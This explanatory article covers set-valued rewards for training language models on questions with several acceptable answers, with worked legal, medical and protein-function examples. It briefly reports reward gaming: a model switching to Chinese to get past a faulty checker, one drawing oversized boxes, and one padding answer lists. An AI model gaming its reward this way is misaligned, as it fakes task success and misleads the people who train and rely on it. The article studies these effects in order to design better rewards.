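# Set-valued rewards for questions with several acceptable answers

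## Why one right answer is sometimes the wrong target

A set-valued reward is a score for training a language model to answer a question with a list, based on how well the whole list matches the answers that a grader accepts. The more common reward depends only on whether a single final answer is right. That works well for arithmetic, but less well for a criminal case in which two sections of the penal code apply, or for a patient whose symptoms fit two diseases.

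### Learning from right and wrong

The common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The trainer has the model write several replies to a question, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program called the checker extracts the final answer from each reply and compares it with an answer key. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. The trainer then adjusts the model to make the better replies more probable and the worse ones less probable.

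"Better" here means better than the other replies to the same question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, gives each reply an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two replies out of eight are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right reply an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (Some versions skip the division.) The update pushes the model towards the right replies and away from the wrong ones. If all eight replies are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, with a 1-or-0 reward the model learns only from questions it answers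 correctly in some attempts but not all.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out that when rewards are 1 or 0, an idealised form of GRPO maximises the arcsine of the square root of the probability that a reply is accepted. This function rises with that probability, so perfect training would produce a model that puts all its probability on accepted answers. A correct answer missing from the key would get zero probability, just as a wrong answer would.

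### Hits, precision and recall

A reference set is the list of answers that a grader counts as acceptable, and it can hold more than one. In *PROSLEX*, Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 Indian court cases in which legal experts had marked the statutes that apply. In one case, three men carrying axes and a plough tried to cross another man's land, killed him when he objected, and threatened the relatives who came to help. The reference set for this case is the two sections of the Indian Penal Code that the experts marked, 302 (murder) and 147 (rioting).

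A model might reply with sections 302, 147 and 506. Section 506 covers criminal intimidation, and the threats make it a tempting guess. These three sections are the answer set, and two of them match the reference set, so the reply has two hits. Precision is hits divided by the size of the answer set, here 2/3. Recall is hits divided by the size of the reference set, here 2/2, or 1. A more cautious reply that named only section 302, murder, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

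### Three reasons to give more than one answer

In the killing over the footpath, both sections apply, and a later discovery will not rule either out. The same is true of another case in PROSLEX, a death by burning after harassment over dowry, which falls under both murder and section 498A, cruelty to a married woman. A good answer set for such a question contains every provision that applies and no others. Long lists are rare. *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (2025) reports an average of 1.4 articles per case in a European human-rights dataset and 1.3 in a Chinese criminal one. But a model that named one correct article per case would still find at most 71% of the articles in the first dataset and 77% in the second.

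*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a different case, a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen who could have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Only one diagnosis is true in this example, and the doctor does not yet know which. A good answer set here lists the diagnoses that are still possible, preferably with a probability for each, and is short enough to help the doctor choose the next test. Since at most one diagnosis can turn out to be true, even a good list of two can never score above 1/2 for precision against the eventual diagnosis.

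Many scientific questions have several acceptable answers. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) built test problems in which several explanations fit the same observations. In one type, an experimenter disturbs one part of a network and records which other parts respond. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C, and disturbing B changes C. A chain from A to B to C fits these observations, but so does the same chain with an extra direct arrow from A to C. The observations can't distinguish the two, so the set of good answers includes every diagram that fits.

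Whether a question has more than one right answer depends more on the question than on the field. For the same patient, the doctor in Puri and colleagues' example might order a complete blood count and a urinalysis. Both tests are appropriate, so the question of which tests to order has two right answers at once. The question of which disease the patient has still has only one, though nobody can identify it yet.

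Other questions have several defensible readings. The answer to "Who discovered oxygen?" depends on what the asker means by "discovered". Carl Wilhelm Scheele made the gas first, Joseph Priestley published first, and Antoine Lavoisier recognised it as an element. A good answer set gives one answer per reading and says which reading each belongs to. *A2Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports alternative answers for 19.0% of 49,938 questions in standard question-answering data. Many of these questions need several steps of research, and different chains of evidence can lead to different, well-supported answers.

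These situations are easy to confuse, as a medical dataset shows. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) simulated roughly 1.3 million patients, each with exactly one disease. A commercial rule-based system generated a differential diagnosis for each patient, which is the list of diseases doctors consider plausible until tests narrow it down. Puri and colleagues use that list as the reference set and describe its entries as simultaneously correct. For one of their patients, a man with a fever who is coughing up blood, the list has nine entries, including pneumonia, tuberculosis, acid reflux and stable angina. Their model answered pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Two of those three are on the list, so the answer has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/9.

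A hit in this setting is a disease that is reasonable to suspect, so a reply could score three out of three and still leave out the disease the patient has. This scoring is defensible because doctors want reasonable suspicions before the tests come back, but it measures agreement with the rule-based system's list, not success in diagnosis.

### What happens to the answer that is not on the list

Suppose the answer key for the two-test example holds only the blood count. The model writes ten replies, of which five propose a blood count, four urinalysis and one a knee X-ray. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so blood count gets an advantage of +1, while urinalysis and the knee X-ray both get −1. The update penalizes a good test as much as a useless one, and over many rounds the model stops proposing urinalysis.

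Models learn to work around a faulty checker. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the checker rejected answers in English, and the model began answering in Chinese. That model could still earn the reward by switching languages, but when the answer key omits a correct answer, a model can earn the reward only by no longer giving that answer.

A complete key would fix the problem with the tests but not the problem with the diagnosis, where the key is already complete because each patient has one disease. Suppose that among patients with this pain and fever, 60% have appendicitis and 40% have a kidney stone. A model that says "appendicitis" with probability q gets an average reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. A model that matched the true odds would average 0.52, and one that always said "appendicitis" would average 0.60. Training therefore pushes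 the model towards always giving the most likely answer, so it never names the correct disease for the 40% of patients with a kidney stone.

The model can also be asked to state its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts from the 1-or-0 reward the squared gap between stated confidence and result. It proves that the best policy under this score is to give the answer most likely to be correct, along with its true probability. On questions with some of the evidence removed, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy (expected calibration error) was 0.03, against 0.37 with the plain reward, and accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). But under this reward, the ideal reply for the patient would still be "appendicitis, 60%", with no mention of the kidney stone.

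### Why a fuller key is not enough

If the answer key in the earlier example accepts both blood count and urinalysis, either answer earns 1, so the correct alternative no longer loses points. But the reward gives the model no incentive to keep producing both answers. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many ways of spreading probability over the accepted answers earn the same maximum reward. For example, a model that always answers blood count earns as much as one that gives each answer half the time.

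In practice, training tends to drift towards favouring one accepted answer. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the average push on an answer is its advantage multiplied by its current probability. With the ten replies above, the average reward is now 0.9, so each accepted test has an advantage of 0.1. Blood count, with a probability of 0.5, gets a push of 0.05, while the other test, with a probability of 0.4, gets 0.04. The model then samples blood count more often, which widens the gap. Sinha and colleagues call collapse onto one answer inevitable under idealised conditions. However, the pushes shrink towards zero as wrong answers become rare, so the argument is better evidence for the direction of the drift than for its speed.

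d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They built problems with several correct solutions that a program can tell apart, such as colouring a graph in any of six valid ways, and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three algorithms on five kinds of problem. The chance that two correct replies differ fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming test problems in more than one way, and after training this fell to as few as 22. All correct solutions earned the same reward, so the narrowing came from the way training maximises the reward.

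Asking the same question many times is a weak remedy. Chen and colleagues derive a simple bound: if K answers carry a share α of the probability, N replies contain on average at most K + N(1 − α) different correct answers. When two answers hold 99% of the probability, a hundred replies yield three at most. d'Aliberti and colleagues saw much the same in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on programming problems with several hundred correct outputs each. About five hundred replies per problem turned up between one and four of them. (They did not isolate the cause in that model, and mixing replies from two different models did help.)

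Some training methods keep a model from losing correct answers. Sinha and colleagues divide an answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the group, and d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each solution and keep training the model on all of them. Both methods spread the answers over many replies, so someone who asks once still gets only one answer. The doctor with the feverish patient needs both diseases in the same reply, which requires the model to give a list and the reward to score that list.

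### Three meanings of "coverage"

Papers on answer lists use "coverage" for at least three quantities. One is recall, the share of the reference set that the model found. Chen and colleagues use the word this way when they write about covering all the explanations that fit. Another is the hit count, which they call the "coverage count". In the example of the man coughing up blood, recall is 2/9 and the hit count is 2.

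Puri and colleagues describe coverage as the average number of correct answers per set, but their formula divides that number by the length of the list, which gives precision, the share of listed answers that are correct. Some of their figures fit the description and others fit the formula. The value of 1.35 for lists of three computer programs must be a count, because a share cannot exceed 1. On medical questions, the value falls from 0.78 for lists of two to 0.62 for lists of five. This fits a share, since the number of correct answers would then rise from about 1.6 to 3.1.

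The third meaning comes from conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that uses held-out questions to set a threshold for which answers enter the list. In this procedure, the coverage rate is the share of questions whose list contains the right answer. A rate of 90% describes the procedure over many patients, because any single list either contains the patient's disease or does not. When every question has exactly one right answer, the coverage rate equals the average recall. When a question has several, someone must first decide whether the list has to contain all of them or just one.

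## Who decides which answers are acceptable

A reward for lists can be no more accurate than its reference set, which may leave out a valid answer or include an invalid one.

In the earlier example of two appropriate tests, the model learned to stop proposing urinalysis because the answer key listed only the blood count. Scoring whole lists does not prevent this, because a reply with both tests has a precision of 1/2, the blood count alone has a precision of 1, and recall is 1 either way. If the reference set instead holds both tests and, by mistake, a knee X-ray, a reply with the two sensible tests has a recall of 2/3, and the model can raise that to 1 only by also ordering the useless X-ray.

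Whoever compiles the list of acceptable answers must decide how much evidence to require before adding one. Requiring more evidence keeps out more bad answers but also tends to exclude more good ones.

### How A2Search finds missing answers

Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off while building the training data for A2Search. They took 49,938 questions, each with one reference answer, from three public collections and looked for other valid answers without human annotators.

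First, five existing search models (language models that can look things up in Wikipedia before they answer) each attempted every question 16 times, for a total of about 3.99 million attempts. For 86.8% of the questions, at least one of the 80 attempts agreed with the reference answer.

A language model then compared each answer with the reference answer, and the researchers discarded every attempt that merely repeated it in other words. If one of the five models never found the reference answer to a question, the researchers discarded all 16 of that model's attempts at it, assuming the question was too hard for the model. After they removed duplicates, 208,829 attempts remained, about 5% of the total.

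When the reference answer is wrong, good models may never produce it, and this second filter then discards their answers. The procedure can add missing answers to an answer key, but it never deletes a reference answer, even a wrong one.

Four commercial models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI o3 and o4-mini) read each remaining attempt and voted on whether the retrieved passages supported the answer. They were told to ignore outside knowledge, so a vote in favour means that the passages support the answer, which is slightly weaker than the answer being true. Two of the co-authors then judged 100 accepted answers at each voting threshold. The last two columns below show their agreement rate multiplied by the number of attempts kept.

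| Votes required | Attempts kept | Human agreement | Valid (estimate) | Invalid (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 56,986 | 64% | 36,500 | 20,500 |
| 2 of 4 | 36,096 | 79% | 28,500 | 7,600 |
| 3 of 4 | 19,529 | 96% | 18,700 | 800 |
| 4 of 4 | 9,655 | 99% | 9,600 | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of three votes. Compared with requiring a single vote, this removes nearly all the invalid answers and about half of the valid ones. These estimates are rough, since each rests on 100 judgments by people who knew the project, but the loss of valid answers is too large to be due to sampling error.

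In the last step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "five" and "5", and the researchers kept one version as the answer and the others as aliases. Overall, 19.0% of questions ended up with an alternative answer. The share was 27.6% in MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps of research, 19.3% in Natural Questions, whose questions are simpler, and 7.2% in 2Wiki. These figures are probably too low because the voting rule discards many valid answers.

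### What the extra answers bought

Zhang and colleagues trained A2Search on the enlarged reference sets, with a reward based on set F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall computed over whole answers. They also trained a comparison model, SinSearch, on the same questions with only the original answers. With 7 billion parameters, A2Search averaged a set F1 of 48.4% on four multi-step benchmarks, against 44.4% for SinSearch. With 3 billion parameters, the gap was wider, at 43.1% against 35.8%.

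SinSearch and A2Search were trained on the same questions with the same setup, so A2Search's advantage did not come from more or easier material. But the instructions also differed: SinSearch had to return one answer, while A2Search could return up to three. Since these four benchmarks accept only one answer per question, a second answer can raise the average by giving the model another chance to match it. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the extra answers in the key and the freedom to list several. Separating the two effects would require training a model that may list up to three answers but is rewarded using only the original key.

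AmbigQA is a better test, because human annotators added the alternative answers, and its questions have 2.1 reference answers on average. A2Search scored 48.1% on it and SinSearch 44.6%. AbgSearch, which used A2Search's instructions but trained on AmbigQA's own 10,036 questions and their human-written answers, scored 47.5%. A2Search never trained on that data. So automatically collected alternatives can work about as well as human-written ones, at least when the model trains on five times as many questions.

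### When two names count as one answer

Even a complete reference set needs a rule for deciding whether an answer matches. The simplest rule accepts only identical strings. Puri and colleagues use it for DDXPlus, where every disease has one official name. Exact matching works badly for open questions. If the reference answer is "Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma", the South African politician, a model that answers "NDZ" gets no credit.

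Adding "NDZ" as an alias fixes that, but a model could then try to score two hits by listing both versions of the name. Zhang and colleagues count this as one hit among two answers, so the extra synonym lowers precision to 1/2.

The rule for matching answers can affect a model's score more than its training does. When Zhang and colleagues replaced string matching with a language model that judged meaning, A2Search's average on the multi-step benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 62.7%, and SinSearch's rose from 44.4% to 57.5%. These gains of 13 to 14 points are larger than the gap between the two models, which was 4 points with string matching and 5 with the language model.

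Soft matching is an alternative that requires fewer resources. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and accepts any pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A low threshold lets related but different diseases count as the same disease, while a high one rejects correct paraphrases.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, give an idea of how unreliable embeddings are for this job. They collected 4,905 different diagnosis strings from 22 language models and needed to convert them into codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. On 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand, the best embedding model ranked the right code first 71.3% of the time. Letting GPT-4o choose among the closest candidates raised this to 93.1%. Lim and colleagues took the nearest code rather than setting a threshold, but a threshold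 would use the same similarity scores.

None of these rules deals well with answers at different levels of detail. One benchmark question asks where the husband of Hayranidil Kadın died. The reference answer is Constantinople, and A2Search also found Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. It is unclear whether these should count as one answer or two.

Ontology propagation handles such cases with a hierarchy of terms. Before comparing the two sets, the grader adds to each every broader term that its entries imply. Lim and colleagues do this with the four levels of ICD-10. Code J11.1, influenza with respiratory symptoms, falls under J11 (influenza), the section J09–J18 (influenza and pneumonia) and the chapter J00–J99 (respiratory diseases). A reference set containing only J11.1 therefore grows to four entries, and different replies score as follows.

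| Reply | Entries after propagation | Shared with reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza with respiratory symptoms (J11.1) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Influenza (J11) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.86 |
| Viral pneumonia (J12.9) | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Respiratory disease (J00–J99) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
| Upper respiratory infection (J06.9) | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
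| Migraine (G43.9) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the grader required identical codes, every reply except J11.1 would score 0, and plain "influenza" would do no better than migraine. Propagation removes that absurdity and introduces a smaller one. "Respiratory disease", which any doctor could say after hearing one cough, beats a specific and nearly right diagnosis. (This assumes that the grader maps the phrase to the chapter heading.)

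Biologists who predict protein functions have dealt with this problem for years. They use a hierarchy called the Gene Ontology, a controlled vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. A protein with a specific function also has all the broader functions above it, a principle that *Predicting protein function via downward random walks on a gene ontology* calls the true path rule. The root term at the top fits every protein, so counting it would give predictions unearned credit. *Beyond Static Structures* (2026) leaves the root out of its scores, including its Jaccard score. *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also weights terms by how specific they are.

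Changing the scoring method can reorder a leaderboard. In Lim and colleagues' comparison, a small medical model called MediPhi ranked 20th of 22 by the share of patients whose disease appeared among its five guesses, and 2nd by F1 with propagation. They attribute the rise to the hierarchy, which gives credit for near misses. But the first measure checks only for the disease the patient has, while the second compares the guesses with the full list of plausible diseases. Their experiment doesn't show how much of MediPhi's rise comes from the hierarchy and how much from the change in reference set.

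### Diagnoses from a simulator

The commercial system behind the DDXPlus reference sets uses a database of 440 diseases, which its makers compiled from more than 20,000 medical papers and had doctors review. Fansi Tchango and colleagues gave the system all of a simulated patient's symptoms at once, answered "no" to any further questions, and got a ranked list of diseases with probabilities.

The researchers then deleted many diseases from the lists because the dataset covers only 49, all linked to coughs, sore throats and breathing trouble. On average they removed 1.78 diseases per patient, with a combined probability of 0.10. For about 1% of patients, the deleted disease was the system's top suggestion. A model that names one of the deleted diseases gets no credit, even though its guess is reasonable.

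The dataset also excludes every patient whose true disease the system failed to list, so the true disease is always in the original reference set. The dataset therefore can't be used to measure how often the system would miss the true disease.

The length of a list also depends on a cut-off. When scoring, Fansi Tchango and colleagues ignore diseases with a probability of 0.01 or less, a limit that a physician on the project approved. One of their simulated patients is a 79-year-old woman with chest pain and a collapsed lung. Her list has seven diseases, starting with unstable angina at 0.262 and ending with the collapsed lung at 0.060. A cut-off of 0.10 would leave four diseases and exclude the one she has.

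During the system's development, clinicians examined real patients and wrote their own lists without seeing what the software had collected. The description of that test gives no agreement rate, so it is unknown how much doctors would disagree with the DDXPlus lists. The documented weakness of DDXPlus is missing entries. Some users also need a different kind of list. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark about patients with several diseases at once, treats the DDXPlus entries as competing explanations and combines patient records to build its own sets of diseases that occur together.

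### Statutes from court records

Legal reference sets usually start from what a court did. *JuDGE* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for writing judgments, uses the statutes cited in the real judgment as the reference set. If the model cites any other statute, it counts as an over-citation and lowers the model's precision.

That is fair only if judges cite everything that applies and nothing else. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* that a decision may omit a statute that could apply and may rely on one whose relevance is debatable. French courts also often apply an article of the Civil Code without naming it, so a program that collects citations will miss those cases.

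PROSLEX, the Indian dataset, adds expert judgment but still relies on court decisions. Adhikary and colleagues covered seven of the penal code's 512 sections. For each one, they had two legal experts pick cases in which the court upheld that section and remove cases where it had been applied at first and later dropped. A reference set therefore can't contain any of the other 505 sections, even if one clearly fits the facts.

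The focus on upheld sections matters in the case of the killing over the footpath, where the reference set leaves out section 506 (criminal intimidation) despite the threats. The threats may not have met the legal definition of that offence, or no court may have upheld the charge. A model that lists section 506 loses precision either way, but it is wrong about the law only if the threats did not meet the definition.

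A senior expert had to step in for about 37% of the PROSLEX cases. Adhikary and colleagues measured how far the two experts' highlighted passages overlapped, so this figure may overstate how often the experts disagreed about the law. Two experts could mark different sentences and still agree that the case was murder.

Floro and colleagues measured how often two legal experts disagreed about whether a French court was applying an article of the Civil Code without naming it. The experts read 1,015 passages from judgments, each paired with an article, and agreed on 66.6% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33. One expert said yes to half the pairs and the other to two-thirds, so much of the disagreement came from one expert being readier to say yes. A third expert settled the 339 disputed pairs and answered no for 92.6% of them.

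Those pairs were chosen to be hard. OpenAI's o3 had already marked every one as a match, so the passages looked relevant. On 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the two experts agreed 98 times. Ordinary statute labels are probably more reliable than the 66.6% suggests, and most of the doubt is probably in borderline cases.

Models have trouble with the same borderline cases. Two-thirds of the false positives from Floro and colleagues' best system fell on disputed pairs. That is only moderately more than their share of the pairs where a false positive is possible, since disputed pairs make up 56% of those with a final label of no. The pattern held for all ten models they evaluated. In training, many penalties for a wrong statute would fall on answers that one of two qualified lawyers had accepted.

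### Protein functions that nobody has found yet

In biology, the people who maintain lists of protein functions say openly that the lists are incomplete. The Gene Ontology database records evidence that a protein has a function, but hardly ever that it lacks one. *Automation of gene function prediction through modeling human curators' decisions* (2018) reports that fewer than 5,000 of the database's nearly 600,000 experimental annotations were negative. A function is usually missing from a protein's list because nobody has tested for it or recorded the result.

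Biologists call this the open world assumption. *Gene Ontology* (2016) warns that evaluators who overlook it will overstate how many false positives a prediction tool produces. The same error would occur in training. For example, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use experimentally supported annotations as their protein labels in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*. A reward built on such labels would penalize a correct function that no laboratory has confirmed.

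The gaps are large and uneven. Liu and Thomas (2019), in *GO functional similarity clustering depends on similarity measure*, compared human genes with their best-studied counterparts in yeast and mice. The human genes had far fewer annotations than expected, especially for processes that involve the whole organism. The true gap is probably larger, since the method treats the well-studied genes as fully annotated. *A thorough analysis of the contribution of experimental, derived and sequence-based predicted protein-protein interactions* notes that a correct prediction is much more likely to count as false in tomato than in yeast, because biologists know yeast much better. A low score on tomato proteins may therefore be a poor measure of the model's accuracy.

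The lists also change quickly. Phan and colleagues found 7,401 proteins that gained experimental annotations between the September 2025 and March 2026 releases of one database. A model that predicted the newly annotated functions in September would have been marked wrong then and right six months later. Curators also remove annotations that turn out to be mistaken, so some answers that were marked right are later marked wrong.

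The field's main competition, the Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation (CAFA), makes use of this delay. Teams submit predictions, and the organisers wait, usually four to six months, for new annotations to accumulate before scoring the entries. Waiting prevents teams from training on the answers, but the list of answers is still incomplete at scoring because many functions take longer than six months to confirm. Phan and colleagues built their system to keep rescoring old predictions as new annotations arrive.

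A trainer can't wait that long for rewards, but can check how much the gaps matter. *Gene Ontology* describes two such checks for evaluations: deleting some known annotations to see whether the conclusions change, and repeating the analysis on successive releases of the database. Either would work for a reward. If deleting a tenth of the reference answers changes which of two replies scores higher, the answers already missing from the list could be affecting the ranking too.

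## Scores that compare two sets of answers

A grader with a reference set still needs a formula to turn the comparison into one number. The usual formulas use only three counts: the number of hits (h), the size of the answer set (a) and the size of the reference set (r). Precision is h/a and recall is h/r.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set match | 1 if h = a = r, otherwise 0 | The two sets are identical |
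| Recall alone | h / r | Share of the reference set found |
| Set F1 | 2h / (a + r) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| F-beta | (1 + β²)h / (a + β²r) | Like F1, but recall counts for more when β is above 1 |
| Jaccard score | h / (a + r − h) | Hits divided by all distinct answers in the two sets |
| Product | h² / (a × r) | Precision times recall |

The harmonic mean is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to the formula in the table. It stays close to the lower of the two values. A reply with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 gets 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55.

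### What each mistake costs

*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses set F1 for questions such as which teams Lionel Messi has played for. If only clubs' first teams count, the reference set is Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain (PSG) and Inter Miami. Three imperfect replies score as follows, where F2 is F-beta with β = 2.

| Answer set | Precision | Recall | Exact match | F1 | F2 | Jaccard | Product |
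|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, PSG | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Barcelona, PSG, Inter Miami, Chelsea, Real Madrid | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Barcelona, PSG, Chelsea, Real Madrid | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Exact match gives no partial credit, so all three replies get 0, the same as a reply of "Chelsea". Recall does not penalize wrong entries, so a reply that named every football club in the world would score 1. Some trainers still use it. The reward in *RemoteAgent* (2026), a system that interprets satellite images, works as recall when an image has several correct labels. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) reports a stricter variant that gives credit only when the reply contains every reference answer, but it does not penalize extra answers either.

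F1 and Jaccard both count wrong and missing entries as equal mistakes, but F1 gives mistakes half the weight. Jaccard equals hits / (hits + mistakes), while F1 equals hits / (hits + half the mistakes). Leaving out Inter Miami therefore lowers the score by 0.20 under F1 and 0.33 under Jaccard.

Each score can be computed from the other. Since 2 − F1 equals 2(a + r − h) / (a + r), dividing F1 by it leaves h / (a + r − h), so

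J = F1 / (2 − F1)

Jaccard rises whenever F1 rises, and the two scores always put replies in the same order.

The product of precision and recall equals Jaccard in the first two rows of the table and is lower in the last. If P is precision, R is recall and J is the Jaccard score, then 1/J = 1/P + 1/R − 1. The reciprocal of the product, 1/(PR), is larger than this by (1/P − 1)(1/R − 1), which is zero whenever precision or recall is 1. The two scores are therefore equal for a reply that only leaves answers out or only adds wrong ones, and the product is lower for a reply that does both.

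The product can also rank two replies differently from Jaccard. A reply that lists eight clubs, including all three of Messi's, scores 0.375 under both formulas. That is lower than the four-club reply's score under Jaccard (0.40) but higher than its score under the product (0.33). Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the product in *JPO* to reward predictions of statutes and criminal charges.

### Charging more for one kind of mistake

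F-beta suits tasks where one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. With β = 2, a missing answer counts four times as much as a wrong one, and the five-club reply now scores higher than the two-club reply. In *VIEScore2* (2026), which trains a model to locate faults in images, raising β from 1 to 2 had the expected effect, increasing recall from 0.534 to 0.695 and lowering precision from 0.411 to 0.334.

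The Tversky index sets the two charges separately:

hits / (hits + α × wrong entries + β × missing entries)

Setting both weights to 1 gives Jaccard, and setting both to 1/2 gives set F1. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give F2. (The β here is a plain weight, unlike the β in F-beta.)

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization*, train models to label videos with the kinds of harm they contain. A filter for children should miss very little, while a filter for misinformation should avoid removing legitimate videos, so the operator picks a target ratio of missed labels to false alarms. If the model misses too many labels during training, a controller raises the penalty for missed labels and lowers the penalty for false alarms, keeping their sum at 2.

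The average Jaccard score on one benchmark rose from 40.66 for the untrained model to 75.44 out of 100 after training. The training included a round of ordinary supervised training, so the reward accounts for only part of the gain.

### Why the same ranking can train differently

Training with F1 and training with Jaccard can lead to different replies, because the model usually can't predict the reference set with certainty and training maximises the average reward over the possible sets. If the model could predict the reference set with certainty, both scores would lead to the same reply.

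The question "What are the three largest cities in Georgia?" could refer to the US state or the country. If the reference set follows the American reading 60% of the time, a reply with the three American cities scores 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.60 under both F1 and Jaccard. A reply with all six cities always has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.67 under F1 and 0.50 under Jaccard. F1 training therefore pushes the model towards listing all six cities, while Jaccard training pushes it towards the three American ones. Both scores give 1 to a perfect reply and 0 to a reply with no correct answers, but Jaccard gives less than F1 to everything in between, so the model has more reason to risk a 0 for a chance at a 1.

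GRPO adds a second reason, because it compares each reply with the group average. Suppose a group of three replies to the Messi question contains a perfect one, the four-club reply from the table and one with no hits. Under F1, the four-club reply scores 0.57, just above the average, so its advantage is +0.12 and training makes it more probable. Under Jaccard, it scores 0.40, just below the average, so its advantage is −0.16 and training makes it less probable. Under exact match, its advantage is −0.71, the same as that of the reply with no hits.

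Exact match also gives a model little to learn from when perfect replies are rare. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applied eight reward formulas to the same 6,000 graded replies. A pass-or-fail reward was above zero for only 0.35% of the replies, while a reward proportional to the grade was above zero for 62.2%. With six replies per group, almost every group would tie at zero under the pass-or-fail reward, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

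Setting the pass mark too low also harms training. *OPERA* (2026) trains a model to find a described object in a video. Its reward applies a pass mark to the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, measured by the Jaccard score on areas. Three runs used the same overlap score with different pass marks. With a pass mark of 0.5, the model reached a final quality score of 53.3. At 0.7, so few early attempts passed that it ended at 21.0, and at 0.3 it learned to draw oversized boxes and ended at 26.7.

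Zhang and colleagues faced a similar choice in *A2Search*, where a reply with at least one match earns a reward of 1 − α + α × F1. With α at 0.2, such a reply earns at least 0.8 no matter how many wrong answers it also contains, and the model learned to list many answers. With α at 0.8 it tended to give a single answer, and with α at 0.4 it produced lists of moderate length.

### Jaccard in practice: rewarding evidence

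*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used the Jaccard score to train models that check factual claims. Each model may search a collection of texts up to three times. It then labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and lists the passages that justify the label. The reference set contains the passages that human annotators chose.

The reward gives the model 1 point for following the required format, up to 1 point for the Jaccard score of its evidence, and up to 2 points for the right label. For supported and refuted claims, a correct label earns 2 points if the model found all the reference evidence, 1 point if it found more than half, and nothing otherwise. He and colleagues added this condition because a model can guess the right label after checking only part of a claim.

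The condition changes which evidence lists score highest. For a claim with three reference passages and a correct label, a reply that cites two of those passages and nothing else gets 1 + 0.67 + 1 = 2.67. A reply that cites all three plus two irrelevant passages gets 1 + 0.60 + 2 = 3.60. Jaccard alone would rank the shorter list higher, but the full reward puts the longer one well ahead because it favours recall much more than Jaccard does.

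He and colleagues trained two open models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. The table gives Qwen's average Jaccard score for evidence before and after training, with GPT-4o, a much larger model, for comparison. Llama started lower on all five datasets and gained more. They trained both models on only the first two datasets.

| Dataset | Before | After | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
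| EX-FEVER | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| FEVER | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| SciFACT | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| HOVER | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Supervised training on GPT-4o's worked solutions barely changed these scores, and on FEVEROUS it lowered them to 0.25. When He and colleagues trained Qwen with the evidence reward, its evidence score kept improving. Without the reward, the score rose for about 40 training steps and then declined, so the reward clearly helped. They tried no other set score, so it is unknown whether Jaccard was the best choice.

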